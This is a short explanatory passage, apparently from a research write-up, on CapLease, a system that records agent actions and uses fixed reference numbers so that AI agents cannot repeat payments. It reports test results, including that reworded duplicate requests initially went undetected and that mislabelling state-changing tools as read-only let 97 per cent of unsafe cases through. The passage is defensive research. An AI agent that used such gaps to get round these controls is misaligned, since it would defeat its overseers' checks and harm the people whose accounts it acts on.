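The CapLease system looks up the action and the user's confirmation before it issues a credential, and returns the existing record if there is one. It marks the action as started before contacting the payment service, so two copies of the agent can't both start it. It also sends the service a fixed reference number. If the agent tries again, the service matches the number and returns the earlier result instead of paying a second time. A service that doesn't check the number could still pay twice.

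In tests with 282 high-risk actions, CapLease prevented every duplicate. A second version, which kept the same records on a server and gave the agent only a reference to them, did too. The protection therefore comes from the record, not the form of the credential, so a bank that used Hossen's gate could keep the same kind of count.

The record helps only if the server recognises when two requests are the same action. In a separate test, 13.9 per cent of request pairs with different wording but the same effect initially went undetected. Rules written for each tool reduced this to 0.9 per cent. CapLease also relies on correct descriptions of the tools. When Xu and colleagues deliberately labelled tools that change something as read-only, 97 per cent of the unsafe test cases got through.
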